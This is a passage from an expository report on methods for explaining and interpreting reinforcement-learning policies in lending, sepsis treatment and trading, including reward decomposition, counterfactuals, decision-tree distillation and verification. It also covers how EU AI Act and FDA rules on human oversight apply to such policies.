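Alternatively, the method can fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones. A feature the network doesn't use then always scores zero, but the method runs the network on customers who could not exist.

A second choice is whether to explain the policy's behaviour, the outcome it achieves or the prediction of that outcome, which Beechey and colleagues treat separately. At the car's first junction, both turnings lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the arrow affects the behaviour (which way the car turns) but not the outcome (the distance travelled). In their other example, an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent and always draws. The predicted result is the same for every position, so no square contributes to the prediction. But when the opponent has two marks in a row and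 the agent must block the line, those two marks contribute most to the outcome.

Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to a value function, which explains only the function's prediction. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that the results have no relation to how an agent behaves or performs. For example, if a high income adds 10 to the estimated value of keeping a credit limit and 10 to the estimated value of cutting it, income has a large Shapley value for each estimate but no influence on the decision.

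The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so 16 features have 65,536 sets and 40 have about 1.1 trillion. Beechey and colleagues came close to the limit of exact calculation with a small version of the puzzle game Minesweeper, which had 16 features and about 175,000 states. Larger policies need estimates based on samples. The researchers outlined a way to make these estimates but did not test its accuracy or speed.

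Beechey and colleagues also proved that a feature's average contribution to behaviour, over all the states the policy visits, is always zero, because positive and negative contributions cancel out. A validator therefore cannot rank features for the whole policy just by averaging their contributions. Shapley values are also easy to misread. They do not identify causes, and Beechey and colleagues report that they had accidentally swapped two features' contributions when interpreting one of their own examples in 2023.

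### Reward decomposition

None of the methods above could have told the bank whether its policy cut the limit because it expected a default or because it expected to lose interest. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, offer a way to find out. The designers keep the parts of the reward separate, and the network learns one Q-value for each part:

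Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … 

The policy still chooses the action with the highest total, but a person can now compare two actions on each part of that total. Suppose a sepsis policy is choosing between two vasopressor doses.

| Part of the reward | Higher dose | Lower dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 62 | 54 | +8 |
| Organ damage | −14 | −9 | −5 |
| Drug burden | −6 | −4 | −2 |
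| Total | 42 | 41 | +1 |

The policy recommends the higher dose because the predicted gain in survival, worth 8 points, outweighs 5 points of extra organ damage and 2 points of extra drug burden. A doctor can see that the decision was close. With the same predictions, the policy would have recommended the lower dose if the designers had given organ damage just over 20% more weight. A patient who cares more about avoiding dialysis than the designers did can object to that weight.

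A table like this becomes hard to read with a dozen parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it. They add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, then list its advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds that total. Here the disadvantages total 7, so survival, at 8, is enough on its own. They also list the fewest disadvantages needed to show why none of the listed advantages could be left out, in this case organ damage.

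Because of discounting, some of the 8 points of survival may reflect an expectation that the patient will leave intensive care sooner, so they do not necessarily mean an 8% better chance of living. The table does not show which of the patient's measurements led to the predictions. To find out, someone would have to change a measurement and see which part of the value changes. The bank could do this with its customer's balance to complete the sentence in its letter explaining why a higher balance counted against her.

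Unlike most of the other methods, reward decomposition has to be planned before training. A bank could train separate values for an existing network afterwards, but those values might not match the single number the network used to make its decision.

How the network learns the parts also matters. In HRA, an earlier method, each part is trained as though it alone will choose all the later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this in a small grid world containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, where they could calculate the correct values exactly. An HRA agent standing next to the treasure kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its value for gold was based on fetching the gold next, and its value for treasure on taking the treasure, so waiting was credited with both rewards.

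In their own method, every part assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest total. Its values ended up almost identical to the correct ones, while HRA's stayed far off. This comparison measures faithfulness directly, but it is possible only when a problem is small enough to solve exactly. The researchers also proved that their method converges on the correct parts when the values fit in a table, but the proof does not extend to neural networks.

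The method exposed a different problem in a simulated moon landing. The task's designers had added small rewards for intermediate steps, such as approaching the landing pad, to help the agent learn. These rewards determined nearly all of its decisions, while the penalty for crashing had little effect. A hospital could use decomposition to check whether the organ-failure rewards in a sepsis policy outweigh the reward for survival in the same way. The separate values for penalties can also reveal errors. Some of HRA's were strongly positive, which is impossible for a penalty and would have been hard to notice in the total.

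### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state shows what would have had to be different for the policy to choose another action. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a minimally changed version s′ of a state s, where the policy chooses action a in s but a different action a′ in s′. The bank's statement that it would have kept the limit if the balance had been below 70% uses the same idea.

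The bank could find that figure by changing one number, but a game screen has far too many pixels for this. Olson and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image into a smaller set of numbers, adjust those numbers until the policy's action changes, and turn the result back into an image. They studied how realistic and useful the images were with 30 people who were not machine learning experts. In a later paper, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), they reported that such images were useful in helping non-experts identify a flawed agent.

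Anyone with access to the policy can check a counterfactual state by running the policy on it and seeing whether the action changes, even if another network generated the state. But an accurate counterfactual can still be unhelpful. For example, a bank might truthfully tell a customer that it would have kept her credit limit the same if she had opened her account ten years earlier.

Gajcin and Dusparic found in 2022 that few methods could generate counterfactuals for reinforcement learning. In her Trinity College Dublin doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gajcin argues that definitions of counterfactuals taken from predictive models are not enough, because two states can look alike and still be many steps apart. She sets five requirements: validity, reachability, recency, plausibility and certainty of outcome. Roughly, the policy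 must choose the alternative action in the new state, and that state must be realistic, only a few steps away and likely to come about despite chance events. Her algorithm, RACCER, searches for states that do well on these requirements. One version explores a tree of possible actions and their results.

In Gajcin's user study, RACCER's counterfactuals helped people understand an agent better than a baseline method's did. In a simulated bike-sharing system, RACCER's explanations were more realistic than the alternatives, but the method had trouble with the large number of possible actions. It could have the same trouble explaining a policy that chooses among many combinations of drug doses.

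The thesis also covers semifactuals, which describe a change that would have made no difference. The bank's customer might be told, "Even if you had paid on the old dates, we would still have cut your limit." Participants rated these explanations highly, but Gajcin found no significant effect on their understanding of the agent.

A further complication in lending is that RACCER searches through sequences of the policy's own actions, which for a credit policy are changes to the credit limit. The customer needs a path of actions she can take herself, such as repaying part of her balance over three months. To describe such a path, the bank would need a model of how repayments change the rest of her record. It would also have to keep using the same network until she had completed the path.

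### Policy summaries

A validator who has to approve a policy for thousands of patients cannot read an explanation of every dose. A policy summary shows her a small number of situations and what the policy does in each. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects them by importance. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The importance of a state is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the actions available in it. If three doses have values of 42, 41 and 40, the importance is 2, and choosing the wrong dose would make little difference. If they have values of 42, 30 and 5, the importance is 37. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the policy in simulation and keeps the most important states, along with the moments just before and after each one. Because the most important states may all be alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV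 compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), summaries have helped people understand what agents can do, but two agents' summaries may look similar even when one agent is much better overall. This can happen because the same states are likely to be important for both agents, and the agents may act alike in those states. The paper therefore proposes summarising where two agents disagree. This seems well suited to a hospital deciding whether to replace one version of a policy with another.

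Offline reinforcement learning makes the importance formula less reliable because the formula depends on the value of the worst action. For a dose that clinicians almost never gave, that value is a guess or artificially low. A state could then enter the summary because the records contain few examples of an action, rather than because the patient's life depended on the choice. Hospitals would also need a simulator to collect the situations, and the simulator might contain errors.

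### Whether people can use the explanations

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning does not test the explanations on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers. They ran their own user study, using a task that has a correct answer.

In one study, researchers trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards. One learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, another to survive, and another to lose a life as quickly as possible. The researchers then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

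| Method | What participants received | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
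| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they were right about half as often with the description. Even their "very confident" answers based on it were right only 20.8% of the time. They felt they understood the forecast of future rewards least, but it produced the second-best results. If a hospital chose an explanation method by asking staff which was clearest, it could easily choose a bad one.

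The forecast's 34.9% accuracy depended heavily on one goal. Participants identified the agent that was trying to lose a life in 50.5% of cases, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards, but they did little better than chance on the other three goals. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal may differ from those the network uses, so that a map consistently leads people to the wrong conclusion.

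The experiment measured how useful the explanations were for one task, not how faithful they were to the network. A saliency map could reflect the network perfectly and still fail to reveal the agent's goal, because it covers only the next action. The two best methods both showed part of the agent's future, as one might expect, because a policy chooses actions for their later rewards.

These percentages may not hold in medicine or finance. The participants were members of the public who spent a median of 14 minutes on a survey about a video game. Some said the task or the explanations confused them, and the researchers would add more questions and attention checks if they repeated the study. A doctor knows far more about sepsis than these participants knew about game-playing agents, which could help her notice a bad explanation or invent a convincing reason for a bad dose. Atrey and colleagues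 also worked with games, and Juozapaitis and colleagues with two small simulated tasks, so neither study measured how faithful explanations are for a clinical or trading policy.

### Matching the methods to legal demands

The laws on automated decisions ask for different kinds of information, and no single method supplies all of it.

| Method | Demand it could help to meet | What it leaves open |
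|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | None on its own; it can suggest tests to a validator | Whether the highlighted input matters for the reason people assume |
| Shapley values for behaviour | Principal reasons in a US credit notice; main elements of the decision under Article 86 of the AI Act | Which reference customer to use; why a factor counted against the person |
| Reward decomposition | The procedure and principles applied, under the GDPR | Which personal data led to the predictions |
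| Counterfactual state | How a change in the person's data would have changed the result, under the GDPR | Whether the same change would work next month |
| Policy summary | A validator's review of the whole policy | The reasons for any one person's decision |

The strongest match is between counterfactual states and the GDPR, because the CJEU suggested that this kind of information might be sufficient in a profiling case, and because the bank can obtain it from the network that made the decision. Reward decomposition could add the objectives that the designers set for the policy. The case for Shapley values is weaker. They produce the ranked list of factors that a credit notice seems to need, but a bank would have to defend its choice of reference customer to a regulator.

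Whichever method it chooses, the bank should measure faithfulness on its own policy before it sends explanations to customers. It could select 1,000 stored decisions in which the policy cut a customer's limit, replace the value of the factor each explanation names first with a borderline customer's value, and rerun the network. If the policy still cuts the limit in 400 cases, the bank needs to investigate them. In some, the explanation will be wrong. In others, two factors will each have been enough to cause the cut, so changing only one makes no difference even though both reasons are real. Changing the factors in pairs would help tell these cases apart.

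## Policies simple enough to read

A bank can avoid much of this checking by using a policy that its employees can read, because the rule they read is then the rule that made the decision. The usual form is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state in which every path ends in an action. This invented tree chooses an insulin dose from a patient's glucose in mg/dL:

- If glucose is below 110, give no insulin.
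- Otherwise, if glucose is below 180, give the small dose.
- Otherwise, if glucose has fallen by more than 30 in the past hour, give the small dose.
- Otherwise, give the large dose.

Each question and each action is a node, and the actions, which end the paths, are called leaves. This tree has three questions and four leaves, so it has seven nodes. A policy good enough for real patients might need thousands of nodes, which may be too many for anyone to read.

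### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. If an explanation model agrees with the original model 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is correct.

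Even when the two models make the same predictions, they may base them on different factors. Models that predict whether someone will be arrested again usually depend on age and criminal history, not explicitly on race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, but that rule would be a false account of how the first model works.

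Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. In one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition to predict credit defaults, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but interpretable models did just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained more by reading their models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

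She also theorizes that simple, accurate models should be common. Many models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Finding the simple one can take a lot of computing and expertise, which she considers worth the effort when the stakes are high.

Rudin suggests that lawmakers could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try some.

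All her evidence comes from predictions. She limits her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, which describes patient records and bank accounts well. But a policy's small inaccuracies can add up over a series of decisions. Her proposed ban would also require a fair comparison of performance, which is harder for policies than for predictions. The premise that little performance is lost therefore needs separate evidence for policies.

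### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

One way to get a readable policy is distillation, in which a simple policy learns to imitate a complex one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that distils a trained network into a decision tree:

1. Run the network and record each state it reaches and the action it chooses there.
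2. Give each state a weight according to how much a wrong action could cost, and draw a sample in proportion to the weights.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree, query the network for its action in every state the tree reaches, and add these examples to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

To copy a network that plays the video game Pong, the researchers repeated the loop 80 times, with ten runs each time.

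Step 4 is needed because the tree will make mistakes that the network does not. If it learned only from the network's runs, it would have no examples of how to recover. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that copying only the network's runs worked less well than also collecting states from the copy's runs. A hospital could do this only in a simulator, because otherwise patients would receive doses recommended by a half-trained tree.

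The weight in step 2 is:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of following the network from state s, and the minimum is the value of the worst available action. If the network always picks the action with the highest value, the weight is the difference in value between the best and worst actions, which HIGHLIGHTS also uses.

Suppose an insulin policy has two possible doses. For a stable patient, the better dose is worth 10 and the other 9.9, so the gap is 0.1. For a patient whose glucose is dropping quickly, the better dose is worth 10 and the other 1, so the gap is 9. An example of the second patient is therefore 90 times as likely to be sampled as an example of the first.

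Now suppose the data contain 50 stable patients and one whose glucose is dropping, and the tree is too small to treat both kinds correctly. A tree that gets only the stable patients right agrees with the network 98% of the time but loses 9 points of value on the other patient. A tree that gets only that patient right agrees 2% of the time and loses 50 × 0.1 = 5 points. Simple imitation would favour the first tree. VIPER would favour the second, because its weights add up to 5 for the stable patients and 9 for the other one.

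Bastani and colleagues proved that agreement with the network can be an even worse guide to a policy's reward than this. In an artificial task, the network moves left along a row of states and leaves the row just before the end to collect a reward of, say, 30. A policy that always goes left matches the network in every state but one, yet it misses the turn and earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere and reaches a different reward of 29.5.

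They also proved a limit on how much reward a copy can lose when it learns with these weights. The proof covers a more general algorithm but not VIPER itself, because decision trees do not meet one of its mathematical conditions. In their experiments, a 3-node tree achieved a perfect score at balancing a pole on a cart, and a 769-node tree did so at Pong. DAGGER, an earlier algorithm without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes to do as well at Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reported that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

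### Agreement over a whole course of treatment

Developers often report fidelity, the share of individual decisions on which a copy and its original agree. Suppose a tree matches a network on 98% of decisions and a patient receives 24 hourly insulin doses. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 24 doses match is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. With the 90% agreement in Rudin's example, that chance would be about 8%. For all 24 doses to match in 95% of treatment courses, the tree would have to match the network on about 99.8% of individual decisions.

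Errors are probably not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 62%. On average, a course contains 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 mismatched doses. If no course contained more than one, 48% of courses would be affected and 52% would match in full. If the tree got every dose wrong for the same 2% of patients, 98% of courses would match. A hospital should count the courses that match in full directly. It should also check which patients are affected, since the second pattern could mean that the tree fails everyone with a particular condition.

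The number of mismatches does not measure the harm they do. One mismatched dose may be harmless, or it may put the patient in a state where the tree makes further mistakes.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, found that higher fidelity can come with lower performance. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values to find states on the borderline between two actions, then fits a simple policy to those states. The original version handled only two actions. Qian and Zhao extended it to the video games Ms. Pac-Man, with 9 actions, and Road Runner, with 18.

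In Ms. Pac-Man, one simple copy of the network matched 82.9% of its actions but scored poorly. In Road Runner, a tree matched only 54.7% and scored higher than the network. The researchers fitted each simple policy to just one borderline state per pair of actions, which gave 36 examples in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner. With so few examples and only two games, the high score may not hold elsewhere, but these results show that a bank or hospital should not use fidelity, the share of actions a copy matches, as a substitute for measuring performance.

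### What a verifier can prove

Formal verification means proving that a policy has some property in every possible state, including states that no test has covered. This is much easier for a decision tree than for a neural network, because a tree divides the possible states into regions with straight edges and takes the same action throughout each region.

In the insulin tree, for example, a verifier can prove that no patient with glucose below 180 receives the large dose, because the only path to that dose requires glucose of at least 180. The verifier can also prove that a small measurement error would not change a particular dose. A patient with a steady glucose of 195 would still receive the large dose if the latest reading were wrong by up to 15.

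Software can check larger trees. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before their 769-node Pong tree would choose a different action, which took less than three seconds for each state they tried. They then used a specialised tool to check a separate network trained on the same inputs. The tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

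Proving something about outcomes also requires equations for how the world responds. Bastani and colleagues had such equations for a simplified Pong, in which the player keeps a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. A decision tree with 31 nodes had played it perfectly in tests. A program then searched for any starting position from which the tree would lose and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree to make it choose a safer action there, ran the search again and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

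The original network did not fail from that starting position, so copying it into a tree seems to have introduced the flaw. The researchers could not tell whether the network failed from some other position. Proofs about a tree apply only to that tree, so a hospital that verifies the tree but lets the network choose doses has proved nothing about the doses its patients receive.

Proofs can also rest on simplifications. The proof for the cart and pole covered only the first ten time steps and replaced the physics with simpler equations. In a related task, the network and its tree both had perfect scores for keeping the pole from falling, but neither met the stricter requirement of stability, which is a guarantee that the system will settle with the pole upright. The researchers had to copy a different controller to get a stable tree.

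Nobody has reliable equations for how a patient with sepsis responds to treatment. A proof based on the AI Clinician's model of patients would assume that the model's implausibly early discharges are realistic. A hospital could therefore prove that a tree never exceeds a maximum dose, but not that patients will survive. A trading firm could prove that a tree never holds more than 1,000 shares, but not that it will make money.

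### Training a readable policy directly

Developers can train a decision tree directly instead of copying a network. The main obstacle is computation. *SPOT* (2025) notes that finding the best tree policy is generally NP-hard, which means no known method can find it quickly in every case. Algorithms that build a tree one question at a time are fast but can miss much better trees.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains decision trees in much the same way as neural networks. A network learns by calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect its results. This doesn't work for a question such as "Is glucose below 180?", because moving the threshold slightly usually changes no decisions. SYMPOL uses yes-or-no questions when it acts, but treats the answers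 as gradual when it calculates how to adjust the tree. A neural network estimates values during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

Developers use the same tree that they train, so nothing is lost in copying. The trees averaged about 50 nodes. A tree that size has about 25 leaves, so a person could read all of it in one sitting.

Reading a tree can reveal a mistake that its scores don't show. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree to reach a goal in a small grid while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. But when they read the tree, they found it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, with no rule for finding the goal. This worked only because the goal was always in the same corner. When they moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, as did policies that nobody could read. They retrained it with the goal and lava in random positions, and the new tree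 succeeded.

A dosing policy might have a similar flaw if one of its rules depended on a single hospital's routine, such as always taking blood at 6 a.m. A doctor could notice that rule in a short decision tree before a second hospital adopted the policy.

Policies can also be written as short, readable programs. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for programs in a simple language that behaved like the network. The programs sometimes drove more smoothly than the networks and were easier to transfer to new tracks. Because this method starts from a trained network, it is closer to distillation than to SYMPOL.

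Researchers can also learn readable policies from doctors' decisions. POETREE, a method published in 2022, builds decision trees that imitate the treatment choices in clinical records. Such a tree can help a hospital see how its doctors treat patients, but imitation alone does not train the tree to make better decisions than the doctors do.

### How much performance readable policies lose

Recent results range from almost no loss of performance to a policy that fails at its task. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports one of the better results, for bridge maintenance. The researchers first trained a soft tree, which answers each question with a probability instead of a yes or no. Its result was 1,577 in monetary units, about 2% from a neural network's 1,541. They then cut the tree down to a single question with two possible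 answers and reported that its performance over 1,000 simulated runs was still comparable. But when they pushed harder for simplicity during training, performance dropped sharply.

Kohler and colleagues tested far more policies, distilling networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, weighted sums and small networks. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, but on simulated robots and Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best copying method. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. Trees tended to do best on the Atari games, and small networks on the simple control tasks.

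Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with distilled trees on five control tasks. In the table below, depth is the largest number of questions on any path, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Neural network | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
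| Driving a weak car up a hill | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Balancing a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |
| Landing on the moon | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |

On the first three tasks, the directly trained tree matched or nearly matched the network. On the pendulum, it was clearly worse than the network but much better than the distilled trees. On the moon landing, all the trees failed badly, even the deeper distilled trees, which averaged 292 nodes, nearly six times as many as SYMPOL's.

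The moon landing result counts against Rudin's premise. The task's state consists of a few clearly defined measurements, such as the craft's position, speed and angle, so it meets her condition of structured data with meaningful features, but the tree lost most of the network's performance. Marton and colleagues suggest that such trees suit tasks with distinct categories better than tasks governed by physical relationships. On one of their grid tasks with lava, SYMPOL outscored the network, 0.953 to 0.760.

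Drug dosing seems closer to the moon landing, since glucose and blood pressure change continuously and the right dose may depend on several measurements at once. But a doctor often chooses among a few standard doses, and a small tree may be enough for that. None of these experiments tested a clinical policy, so they do not show what a hospital would lose by using a small tree.

In Rudin's defense, the training method may be at fault, and a good small tree for the moon landing may exist. Rudin points out that when an algorithm does not search for the best model, it is hard to tell whether the algorithm or the simple form caused a poor result. VIPER's tree copy of a network that controlled a running robot also scored only about 4% lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189), but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

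### Reading one decision and reading the whole policy

A tree with 9,757 nodes has 4,879 leaves. An employee could explain any one decision by following its path from the top, which might take about a dozen questions if the tree were well balanced. But at one minute per leaf, a validator would need about 81 hours to read every rule. She would probably forget most of them by the end, and she could easily miss that two rules far apart in the tree treat similar patients differently.

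Kohler and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of readability. They estimate how hard one action is to work out from the time a computer takes to do so, and how hard the whole policy is to read from the size of its code. They first rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step instructions, because a compact command could otherwise hide thousands of calculations. The researchers used these measurements instead of tests on people, and found that their conclusions were similar to those of earlier user studies.

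*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the distinction to VIPER. A person can always list the rules that led to an action, but cannot realistically work through a deep tree's calculations by hand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches from distilled trees after training to make them easier to read, which helps only if the shorter tree still performs well.

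Size is not the only obstacle. A policy may also be short but hard to understand, as with this linear policy from Kohler and colleagues for driving a weak car up a hill. It calculates three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

Do not push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.03, the scores are about −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. Anyone with a calculator can check this, but few people could describe the strategy from the numbers alone. SYMPOL's tree for a similar task is larger, but Marton and colleagues could summarise its main rule as accelerating in the direction the car is already moving.

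The bridge policy has a related weakness. Its single question compares a weighted combination of measurements with a threshold, so an engineer has to understand the weights as well as the question. Kohler and colleagues report that earlier user studies found ordinary decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations.

To understand a tree, people also need to know what its measurements represent. Qian and Zhao's trees for Ms. Pac-Man use 16 numbers that a network extracted from the screen. One path checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608, before selecting action 7. The path is short, but nobody knows what the features represent, as the researchers acknowledge. A hospital would have the same problem if it built a tree on features that a network extracted from X-rays.

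### Replacing the network or explaining it

Once a bank has distilled its network into a tree, it can either replace the network with the tree or keep the network and use the tree to explain it. If the bank replaces the network, it needs to know how well the tree performs, and fidelity to the old network no longer matters. If it keeps the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and whenever the two disagree, the tree gives reasons for a decision the bank did not make. The bank could check each case and withhold the explanation when the decisions differ, but this would not reveal cases in which the tree and the network reach the same decision for different reasons.

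In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) used order-book data to train a policy that could buy one unit of an asset, short-sell one unit, or do nothing. They then distilled it into a linear policy that imitates the original most closely where the choice of action matters most. Unlike VIPER, their method can learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. The linear policy followed a simple rule. It bought when the quantity traders wanted to buy at the best price exceeded the quantity on offer, and short-sold when it was smaller.

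Traders could use this rule without caring how the original policy worked. Dispoto and colleagues report that it was profitable and performed satisfactorily compared with the original. It is less convincing as an explanation, because it uses only two inputs, whereas the original policy's importance scores suggested that most of its inputs mattered. The rule may have captured the profitable part of the original's behaviour but left out much of what determined its individual trades.

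The original policy consisted of boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, so the result does not show that the method can simplify a deep network for trading. The experiment was also easier than real trading because it had no transaction costs, and the researchers found they could train the policy to look only one step ahead. Suppose the rule gains €0.01 per step on average and each unit traded costs €0.02. Switching from owning one unit to being one unit short means selling two units, which costs €0.04, so the rule has to hold each position for more than four steps to make a profit. A policy that accounts for these costs has to plan further ahead, and a two-input rule may no longer be enough.

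Replacing the network with a tree would help the bank with its unfinished letter to the customer. If the tree had cut her limit, the bank could tell her exactly which rule it had applied. It could also tell her what would restore her limit, provided the tree contained such a rule and the bank promised to keep using it. But the bank still could not explain why a higher balance counted against her, because the tree contains the threshold but not the network's predictions about defaults and interest that led to it.

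Even the list of reasons for a decision can depend on how the tree is arranged. In the bank's tests, the later payment dates led to a cut at a balance of 75% but made no difference at 85%. Suppose the policy always leaves the limit unchanged when the balance is below 70% and always cuts it when the balance is 80% or more. One tree could check the balance first, and check the payment dates only if the balance is between 70% and 80%. Another could check the dates first, then use a cutoff of 70% for customers who pay later and 80% for everyone else. Both trees make the same decision for every customer. But at a balance of 85%, this customer's path through the first tree includes only her balance, while her path through the second also includes her payment dates.

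## What the supervising professional must understand

A doctor, nurse or credit officer who reviews a policy's recommendations rarely has time to read the policy, even if it is a decision tree. She sees one recommendation and has to accept or override it. Her oversight is meaningful if she understands the limits of the system's output, can notice a bad recommendation, and has the time and authority to override it. An organisation can grant authority in a job description, but it has to test its staff to find out whether they notice bad recommendations.

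### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and any features that help to explain its output. The article does not prescribe an explanation method.

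Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with oversight measures that match the risks and the system's autonomy. The table applies the abilities listed in the article to a doctor using a sepsis policy.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this means for the doctor | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Know that the policy has not read the medical notes | She has to remember what is missing from the screen |
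| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice | Form her own view of the dose | Knowing about the bias may not prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a Q-value of 42 is not a 42% chance of survival | The number looks like a percentage |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Prescribe a different dose | She cannot take back fluid the patient has already received |
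| Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | Take over the dosing herself | The patient still needs treatment after the policy stops |

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other postponed high-risk rules.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of bad recommendations that overseers must catch. A bank could measure the share a credit officer catches by mixing 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into the 1,000 she reviews each month and blocking those 20 from taking effect. If she approved 15 of them, her review would give customers little protection, however good the instructions were.

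### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, a professional's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and so from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for this exclusion:

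1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

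Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it remains a device and the FDA's device rules apply.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also include information about the individual patient, such as any missing or unexpected values. In one of the agency's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, so the doctor has time to review it, but the software still fails the criterion because she cannot find out which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

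This list suits predictive models better than policies. A developer could describe a dosing policy's inputs, data and test results without mentioning the reward, so the doctor would not learn how heavily the designers had penalised organ damage. The guidance suggests describing "the logic or methods relied upon", which could include the reward, but it does not mention rewards.

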